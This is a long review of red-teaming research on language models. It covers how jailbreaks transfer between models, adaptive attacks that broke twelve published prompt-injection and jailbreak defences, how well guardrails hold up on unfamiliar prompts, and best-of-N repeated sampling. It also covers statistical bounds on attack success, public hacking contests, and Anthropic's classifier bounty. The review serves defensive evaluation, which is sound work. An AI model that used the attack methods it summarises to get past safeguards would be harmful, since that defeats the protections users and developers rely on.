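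Models from different developers can respond very differently to the same attacks. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July, attacks that broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four models presumably learned from much of the same public text, and all can follow a jailbreak's instructions, so the results suggest that shared text and abilities are not enough to make a jailbreak transfer.

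Models therefore share weaknesses, but to different degrees. Attacks transfer most reliably between versions of one model and between classifiers trained on the same photographs, and much less reliably between language models that different companies have trained and guarded separately. This is more encouraging for defenders than the early results were, because safety training and filters can evidently remove a weakness that other models keep. However, fixing one model does little to protect the others unless their developers do the same work.

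Transfer also matters within a single system, because an attack that beats one filter can transfer to the next. The experiments on models suggest that this will happen often if both filters are built from the same base model. Nobody in these studies measured how often it happens with the filters that companies use.

A red team can reuse old jailbreaks with almost no effort, and the DeepSeek case shows why it should. But a model that passes has resisted only attacks made for other models. It may still be easy to fool with attacks made for it, as were the two models that Tramèr and colleagues trained on modified digits.

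## Whether defences built on known attacks stop new ones

A defence can do very well on a collection of known attacks and still be easy to beat. People collected those attacks because they worked on earlier models, so hardly any were made for the defence under test, and attacks that work on one model often fail on another. The collection is usually public too, so the defence's developers may have trained on it or on similar prompts.

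Average scores also hide weaknesses. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, made by rewording each of 20 tricks 50 times. A filter that recognises 19 of the tricks blocks 95% of the prompts. But an attacker who discovers the remaining trick can get past the filter every time.

### A decade of broken image defences

Nasr and colleagues recall that leading conferences regularly published defences for image classifiers, which variants of simple, known attacks then defeated. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues cite Carlini's assessment that a decade of work and thousands of papers had brought "limited progress".

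Many of these defences relied on a fixed set of altered images, and an attacker could make new ones for the finished network. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it searches for new attacks throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of change included in that search. They consider tests of language-model defences worse than tests of image defences were ten years ago. Many of these tests reuse a list of old jailbreaks, and others run a standard attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

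### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences in October 2025. Each attack repeatedly proposed some inputs, scored how close each came to the attacker's goal, selected the best, and used them to decide what to try next. Three types of attack were automatic. One used the model's gradients, which show how its output scores would shift if a token changed. Another used a language model that was rewarded for writing better attacks, and a third used a language model to rewrite the most promising attempts so far. In the fourth, people did the work by hand.

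Three of the defences change only the prompt. Two mark or repeat trusted text, and the third, RPO, adds a passage that a program has optimised to block harmful requests. Attacks against RPO succeeded 98% of the time.

Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, both failed every time. The MetaSecAlign paper reported that a benchmark's fixed injections succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

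Four of the defences are filters. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, an academic design.

The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden code word and ignore the input. If the model fails, the input has probably hijacked it. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and treats any action the agent repeats as a sign of injection. With Data Sentinel in place, the attack made the model perform the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking program had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when it was given details of how the defence worked.

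Most of the 12 had originally reported success rates near zero.

The human attacks came from an online contest in which more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and, between them, beat all 40 challenges. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours people, because many contestants worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

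### The model behind the defence

How much a defence adds depends heavily on the model it protects. Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences on agent tasks with several models, using both a fixed attack template and the adaptive search. The attack success rates for two of the models were:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
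|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Marking trusted text | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Fixed attacks on the two defences that mark or repeat trusted text succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. However, the 1% figure comes from a model already trained with MetaSecAlign to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, marking text barely helped even against fixed attacks.

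All the fixed attacks failed against GPT-5 Mini even without any defence. A developer who tested only with those attacks would have given all seven defences a perfect score on this model, including two filters that did not reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it reduced the share of normal tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

### Broken, but at what price

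Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power. They say they want to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. This is standard practice in security, but it means that a 95% attack success rate doesn't refute the weaker claim that a defence makes attacks harder.

In their tests, the search was allowed 800 queries per scenario. When it succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. No defence raised this number to more than about three and a half times what the same model needed without one. These figures leave out the scenarios where the search failed, and each query also required work from the language model that wrote the attacks. Even so, the extra queries would make little difference to an attacker with an automated tool.

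The contest results suggest a larger effect for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. Attacks succeeded in 11.1% of submissions without a defence and 0.4% with MELON, so each success took about 28 times as many tries on average. But for one version of GPT-5, the success rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Both comparisons are imprecise because each uses a single pair of tasks and contestants differed in skill.

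The attackers also had information that a criminal might lack. The search received the filters' confidence scores, and contestants could see the agent's reasoning and actions.

Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which would have stopped the attacks in most of the scenarios. None of the 12 defences was a leading developer's full set of safeguards for its own model, and some such sets have since held up in tests.

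### Guardrails on unfamiliar prompts

A guardrail can do much worse on new prompts even if nobody has adapted them to evade it. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a small filter on artificial examples of harmless prompts and injections. The filter classified every prompt correctly when the test set was a random tenth of the training collection, but 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a prompt it had trained on. Akhi then left three types of attack out of the training data and used a test set in which most attacks were of those types. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66% that a filter would score by labelling every prompt an attack.

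*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar gap with real datasets. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, trained probes on 18 public collections of attacks and harmless prompts. When the training data included examples from every collection, the probability that a probe gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested each collection with a probe trained only on the others, which means about 22 times as many pairs were ranked wrongly.

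Many prompt collections contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can often get the right answer by recognising which collection a prompt came from. Another classifier could identify the source up to 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that seemed to be such shortcuts hardly changed the results, and Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

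Fomin also found that widely used guardrails work well against some kinds of harmful input but poorly against others. Meta's Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. PromptGuard 2, also from Meta, caught every attempt to extract hidden information but only 37.3% of injections in documents and other outside material.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared how often guardrails classified 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 newly written ones correctly:

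| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
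| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |

Some of these drops are misleading, because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guardrail that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Young's totals imply that Llama Guard 3 8B caught only about a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in either set, so its 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different share of harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop is real, because by the same calculation it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones.

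Young wrote the new prompts to look like ordinary business or research questions, and may have favoured styles that seemed likely to work. Some also have an innocent reading, like Vassilev's question about bank encryption. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a database. A guardrail that lets this through hasn't necessarily missed an attack pattern. The results don't show whether guardrails did worse on the new prompts because of this ambiguity or because developers had trained them on the public ones.

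### One prompt or a whole conversation

Fixed tests usually send a single prompt and score the answer, but an attacker who is refused can rephrase the request or build up to it gradually. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models both ways in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 conversational attacks across the 15 models.

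Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single prompts and 24.68% of the time in conversations. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16%, and for Gemini 3 Pro from 18.10% to 73.35%. Single-prompt tests alone would have made GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look about equally resistant.

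Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often over several turns than with a single prompt. For Nova Micro, the success rate fell from 64.91% to 30.85%. But an attacker can always start a conversation with the prompt that works by itself, so having more turns can't make attacks less successful. The two tests must have differed in other ways, such as which requests they contained, and those differences could also account for part of the increase in other models.

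Cisco sells defences for AI systems, so it benefits if customers think models are unsafe without them. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the extra filters that a finished product might have. Their results are good evidence that single-prompt scores can mislead, but weaker evidence of how easily someone could break a particular product.

### Learning from a few examples

Even so, a few known attacks can help improve a defence a lot. Peng and colleagues tested how well a developer could block a kind of jailbreak after seeing it once. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six published jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained a filter on the imitations and on harmless prompts.

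On average across three models, the retrained filter cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. For variants it hadn't seen, such as one that used a different code to disguise the request, the reduction was more than 15-fold. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average without them and about 1.3% with them. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

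However, the test attacks weren't adapted to the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the method works may design attacks around it. Developers also have to notice a jailbreak before they can respond to it, and that may be too late if a single answer or action is enough to do the damage.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested a similar idea on jailbreaks that people shared online between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, the overall miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts.

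This works because shared jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector recognised most new ones and could learn from them. If a jailbreak is completely new, the detector may label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label. To find such cases, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, combines it with questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector but caught some that the detector had missed. The study assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

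In November 2026, Akhi reported that training a filter on a few examples of new attacks can make it block harmless prompts. Akhi added 24 examples to the filter's training data, covering attacks that encode an instruction and attacks that split it into pieces. On a test of these attack types and harmless prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The filter also caught attacks built from templates it hadn't seen. But it had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack, and the share of harmless encoded prompts it allowed fell from 92% to 9.3%. Peng and colleagues saw no such problem, but they measured false alarms on ordinary chatbot conversations, where encoded text is probably rare. To avoid this side effect, a developer needs training examples of harmless prompts in the same unusual forms as the attacks.

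### From rewordings to new mechanisms

Defences seem to carry over best to rewordings of a known attack, as the 240-fold reduction suggests, but they can also carry over to new subjects. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a filter that recognised unsafe prompts on four risk topics even though its training included no examples from them. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2%. The prompts on these topics didn't necessarily use new ways of asking, though.

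New combinations of known tricks are harder to stop, but some evidence suggests that training can prepare a model for them. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that many apparently new jailbreaks recombine a limited set of skills. They extracted such skills from known attacks, used them to reconstruct attacks they had held back, and trained a model on varied combinations of the skills. They report that the model then resisted unseen jailbreaks well. This suggests that one defence may be able to stop many variants, at least while attackers keep using the same skills.

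Results vary widely for attacks that use new mechanisms. Before Akhi added the 24 examples, the filter caught 88% of the attacks that split an instruction into pieces but only 18% of those that encoded it, though it had trained on neither type. This may be because the pieces still contained readable words, while the encoded text didn't resemble anything in the training data. More examples of the familiar types didn't help, as accuracy was about the same with a quarter of the training data as with all of it.

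However, attackers often don't need a new mechanism. Every strategy that Nasr and colleagues noticed in their automated search was already in research papers or online. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes an attacking model that started from ideas in published jailbreak research. After its first round of training, it succeeded 73% of the time against a defence based on the same method as Circuit Breakers. In both cases, the attacker adjusted known tricks until some version worked.

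Good results against rewordings and combinations of known attacks are therefore averages over attacks that don't adapt to the defence. If retraining cut a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 4%, an attacker who made 50 independent tries would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Retraining can still protect users if the developer detects the failed tries and responds before one succeeds.

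## What a red team's sample says about attacks it did not try

A red team can try only a tiny fraction of the possible attacks, so a developer has to generalise from a sample to learn about the rest. Pollsters do this with about 1,000 voters, and they can calculate the likely error because they pick the voters at random. Red teams usually don't pick their attacks at random, and attackers don't either.

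### When every attempt fails

Suppose a red team draws 1,000 attacks independently from one source, such as a program that writes jailbreaks, and all of them fail. If attacks from this source succeeded 0.3% of the time, the chance of 1,000 failures would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the source's success rate is at most 0.3%. If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

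A rate of 0.3% still allows 3,000 successes in a million attempts of the same kind. To lower the limit to one in a million, the team would need about three million attempts without a success. FAR.AI uses similar reasoning to derive a minimum price for an attack from a test with no successful attacks.

The calculation works only if the attempts are independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 20 tricks reworded 50 times each, and all the rewordings of a trick succeed or fail together, the team has effectively made only 20 attempts, and the limit is 14%.

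Even a perfectly run test gives an upper limit on the success rate only for attacks drawn from the same source as the test prompts. Suppose a trick always works, but the program writes it only once in a billion prompts. The 0.3% limit can then be correct even though an attacker who has read about the trick online succeeds every time. More generally, if an attacker is up to K times as likely as the tester to send any given prompt, the attacker's success rate can be up to K times the tester's. A 0.3% limit therefore guarantees nothing once K reaches about 334, and in this example K is a billion. An adaptive attacker also learns from each refusal and moves towards prompts that the tester would hardly ever have drawn.

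### Counting the kinds of attack seen only once

When some attacks do succeed, a red team can estimate how often it would meet successful attacks of a kind it hasn't seen. The method, now called Good-Turing, grew out of wartime code breaking at Bletchley Park. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to a 1953 paper in which I. J. Good reported on his work there with Alan Turing. The probability that the next attempt will be of a new kind is roughly

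(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of attempts).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 independent attempts succeed, and the team sorts them by technique. One technique succeeded 24 times, another 12 times, four twice each and six once each. The team counts the 950 failed attempts as one category. Because six techniques succeeded exactly once, the estimated chance that a new attempt succeeds through a technique not yet seen to work is 6/1,000, or 0.6%. In another million attempts from the same source, the team should expect about 6,000 successes from techniques that never succeeded in the first test.

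To see why this works, we can leave out one attempt at a time. If the technique in that attempt appears nowhere else, it would have been new to a team that had seen only the other 999. This is true of six of the 1,000 attempts, so the next attempt should have about a 0.6% chance of using a new technique.

The estimate is rough for a test of this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the same method to facts in training data, gives a guarantee that the error is at most

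1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − γ, where N is the number of attempts. For 1,000 attempts and 95% confidence, this is 16 percentage points, far more than the estimate itself. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the typical error in this example would be about 0.4 points. To guarantee an error below half a point, the team would need about a million attempts.

The estimate also depends on how the team groups its attacks. If it treats every wording as a separate kind, all 50 successes are unique and the estimate rises to 5%. If it groups the six rare techniques under "other", no kind appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero. The estimate is also zero when every attack fails, and then the team can use only the 3/n limit.

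### Forecasting the riskiest query

A failed attempt is still informative if the tester measures how close it came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating the probability that each query produces a given harmful output. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

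Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, implies that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls along a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

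For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the harmful output with probability 10^-6, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so with probability 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the harmful output about 1.7% of the time (10^-1.78). A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

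The researchers checked the method on queries written by a version of Claude trained only to be helpful, with 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of the experiments, they calculated the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling answers. They tested two Claude models, each with and without safety training. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

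A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful help because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that suggested harmful help. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one query in a large set produces a harmful answer. That chance can be high even when no single query is very risky. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they started from 1,000 queries.

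The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. Here the source was a language model following a fixed instruction, which is a form of automated red teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), an early paper on that approach, reported tens of thousands of failures but warned that the method "does not promise to find all critical oversights". A forecast extends the test to more queries of the same type, so it can't account for an attack that the query-writing model would never produce. The researchers could check forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas popular models receive billions of queries a day.

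### Trying again and again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer the next time. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how much an attacker gains by trying again in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They made random changes to the text of 159 harmful requests and sent up to 10,000 versions of each to the leading models of the time. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any version got a harmful answer, and people checked the answers an automatic grader flagged.

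When the researchers sent each request once without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of them. When they sent altered versions, it gave harmful answers to 41% of the requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o did so for 89% within 10,000 tries. A prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so a red team that tried it once would usually have recorded a failure.

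Hughes and colleagues found that these results roughly followed a power law,

−ln S = a × N^(−b),

where S is the share of requests broken after N tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −ln S fell from 0.89 at 100 tries to 0.25 at 10,000, a factor of 3.6. If another hundredfold increase had the same effect, −ln S would be 0.07 after a million tries, and 93% of the requests would be broken. The researchers tested such forecasts by fitting the law to the first 1,000 tries and predicting the results after 7,200 or 10,000. The average error was 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks, but the forecasts were too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

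Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explained how such a law could arise. A request that succeeds with probability θ on each try remains unbroken after N tries with probability (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially with N. Across many requests, the unbroken share falls more slowly because the easy ones break early and the hard ones remain. If θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, this share eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The exponent α depends on how many requests have a success rate close to zero. Once most requests are broken, this is almost the same law that Hughes and colleagues fitted.

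Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests that would be broken within 1,000 tries, for three attack methods, two models and two automatic judges. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple method that used each request's observed success rate. The simple method predicts that a request that resisted 100 tries will never be broken, although 100 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 3% per try.

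They also found that the attack that works better on the first try may not work better after many tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, prompts from a model trained to write attacks worked more often at first than random changes to the text, but the random changes overtook them by the 15th try. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained model's prompts on 75%. A red team that tried each attack once would have ranked the trained model higher, even though random changes work better for an attacker who keeps trying.

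*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) argues that the exponent isn't constant. In Biroli's model, each request has a basic level of resistance, and each altered version adds a random amount to it. Very hard requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the share of requests still unbroken falls faster and faster as the tries increase. On a small open model, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred. A forecast with a fixed exponent therefore makes the system look safer than it is, which may explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for easily broken models.

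Biroli used up to 100 altered versions of each request to predict what share of requests would remain unbroken after as many as 10,000. His predictions for two models were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2 for the method of Feng and colleagues. In an earlier report, the curve of this share turned exponential after many tries. Biroli suggested this happens because a test set has a limited number of requests, so the curve shows only the hardest one once all the others have been broken. He tested models with 3 to 9 billion weights and mostly added noise to their input activations instead of changing the text, so the shape of the curve for the best-guarded commercial models is still unknown. His mathematical model also doesn't cover attacks that learn from earlier tries.

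All of these curves depend on how answers are judged harmful. One of Biroli's automatic judges flagged 4.4% of a set of answers as unsafe, and another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. When people checked samples without knowing the verdicts, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The choice of judge matters even more when the attacker gets many tries, because one false alarm is enough to count the attack on a request as successful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests seemed to succeed 100% of the time when the test only looked for typical refusal phrases. The figure was 50% when a language model judged the answers and 42% in an informal check by hand.

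### What large contests found

Public contests draw on many people's ideas, so they depend less on one program's methods. In the 2023 contest HackAPrompt, more than 2,800 people tried to make three language models print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) separates the prompts that people tried on a practice page from those they entered for a score. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in March and April 2025 in which 22 models acted as agents in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and health care. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up with 13 models, in which an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer.

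| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, practice page | over 2,800 in all | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| HackAPrompt, entries | as above | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83.2% |
| 2025 agent contest | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | about 3.4% |
| Follow-up agent contest | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

The two HackAPrompt rates differ by a factor of 11 because people mostly entered prompts that they had already seen work. The organisers of the 2025 contest divided successes by user sessions instead of attempts and reported an overall rate of 12.7%. The rate was 5.7% in sessions with direct attacks in the chat and 27.1% in sessions with instructions hidden in other material. None of these figures is the chance that an attack on a real product will succeed.

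HackAPrompt's contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis, although the organisers and many contestants believe it can be solved. Contestants also submitted fewer prompts for it, perhaps because they saw no sign of progress and gave up, so their failure to solve it is weaker evidence of safety than it would have been if they had tried more.

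There were far fewer kinds of attack than successful prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues listed 29 techniques, drawing on both the contest and earlier research. The 2025 contest's organisers grouped attacks by similarity and described common strategies, including false system instructions and imitations of the model's own reasoning. They also found templates that worked elsewhere when only the request was changed. One template succeeded in 58% of the settings on Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the follow-up, Dziemian and colleagues used language models to write over 150,000 descriptions of the strategies in people's attacks. A program sorted these into almost 1,000 groups, which the researchers and another model merged into 27 strategies. The number of kinds therefore depends heavily on how broadly each kind is defined.

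The follow-up also shows how much a large sample can depend on a few people. Its most widely applicable attack was a template with 63 nearly identical versions, all from one person, which worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models. Without that person, the contest would still have collected thousands of successful attacks, but it might have missed this weakness.

Successes in the follow-up rose roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants weren't running out of attacks that worked. They may not have been finding new kinds of attack, though, because someone who reuses one good template also adds successes at a steady rate. For several models, successes became more frequent after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found a strategy they could reuse. A test that stopped earlier would have made those models look safer.

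A sample of attacks on one model can also give a false impression of how vulnerable another model is. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but contestants broke Opus in 13 of 37 settings. The attacks that broke Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

A contest's rules affect the sample too. HackAPrompt gave higher scores to shorter prompts, and Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each of their challenges. Contestants therefore had a reason to neglect long attacks, which a real attacker could use freely.

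### What practitioners look for

Professional red teams don't usually try to draw a fair sample. One of the eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues took from Microsoft's work on more than 100 products is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". A benchmark measures harms that someone has already defined, whereas Microsoft's team also looks for new ones. For example, the team ran a test that a list of known harmful requests would not have included. To find out whether a persuasive model could run a scam, the team jailbroke the model and connected it to software that recognises and produces speech, so that it could talk to a victim.

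The team also skips tests that are unlikely to reveal anything, such as hiding instructions in encoded text that a small model may not understand. It favours simple techniques because it expects real attackers to use them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had got past a detector of fraudulent sites, often through basic tricks such as cropping an image or stretching a logo. They also recommend attacking the whole product. In one operation, the team combined several weaknesses to make an application run a script that extracted private user data, which a test of the model alone could not have shown.

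These choices help a team find serious failures quickly, but they mean its success rate can't be used to estimate how often a product fails. A skilled team that concentrates on weak points should cause failures more often than ordinary users encounter them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often that failure occurs. Microsoft's team passes the weaknesses it finds to the product's developers to repair, and its last lesson is that this work "will never be complete".

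### Which claims a report can support

A red team can be most confident in claiming that a failure exists. One successful attack is enough to show this, provided that readers agree the result was harmful and can check the record. The red team should also report how often the attack works, because Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time. Even an attack that rarely works exposes a real failure if an attacker can easily repeat it.

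A report can also show that one system is weaker than another under the same test, provided the measurements are valid (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). In the follow-up agent contest, attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance or the number of attackers. But Gemini's reasoning was switched on and Opus's was off, so the conditions weren't identical. Comparisons between separate studies are much riskier. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing only the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

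If a team's attempts are independent and come from a known source, the team can estimate a success rate, set an upper limit on it or forecast the result of more tries. Readers can use these numbers only if the report describes the source of the attacks, the number of tries per request and the method of judging answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends publishing the individual attempts and the results for different numbers of tries, which would let others check a forecast or apply a stricter judge.

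A report of results on test prompts cannot support a claim about coverage of all attacks. To turn "99% of our test prompts" into "99% of attacks", a vendor would have to know how often attackers will use each possible prompt, including prompts nobody has written yet. Attackers can also change those frequencies at any time.

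## What it costs to break the best-guarded models

A red team can record how much work it took to find a successful attack, but not what share of all attacks a defence would stop. The most detailed public records of that work cover Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against requests for help with weapons, and four commercial models that FAR.AI tested in July 2026.

### Filters trained from written rules

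Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the model may and may not provide. Anthropic's example permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training then writes many questions and answers on every topic in the list. A program translates and rewords these examples and puts some in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model writes further attacks. Anthropic trains the classifiers, which are also language models, on all this material and on harmless text.

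One classifier reads the prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The classifiers are partly pattern-based, because their training includes known jailbreaks. But the developer starts from a list of forbidden subjects, and can cover a new subject by adding it to the list and generating examples, without waiting for anyone to collect attacks.

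### Thousands of hours of attempts

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (with error bounds of about 3,200 and 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers, even at half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. One attack seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. This means the software that connects a guardrail to its model is also part of the attack surface.

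The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic trained a more selective version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They increased the computing required by 23.7%. The test was static, so although some of the prompts were designed to get past classifiers, none were adapted to these particular ones.

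In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. Nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants later did. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total and judged that only one had used a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, so finding one universal jailbreak took roughly as much effort as the stricter prototype had withstood.

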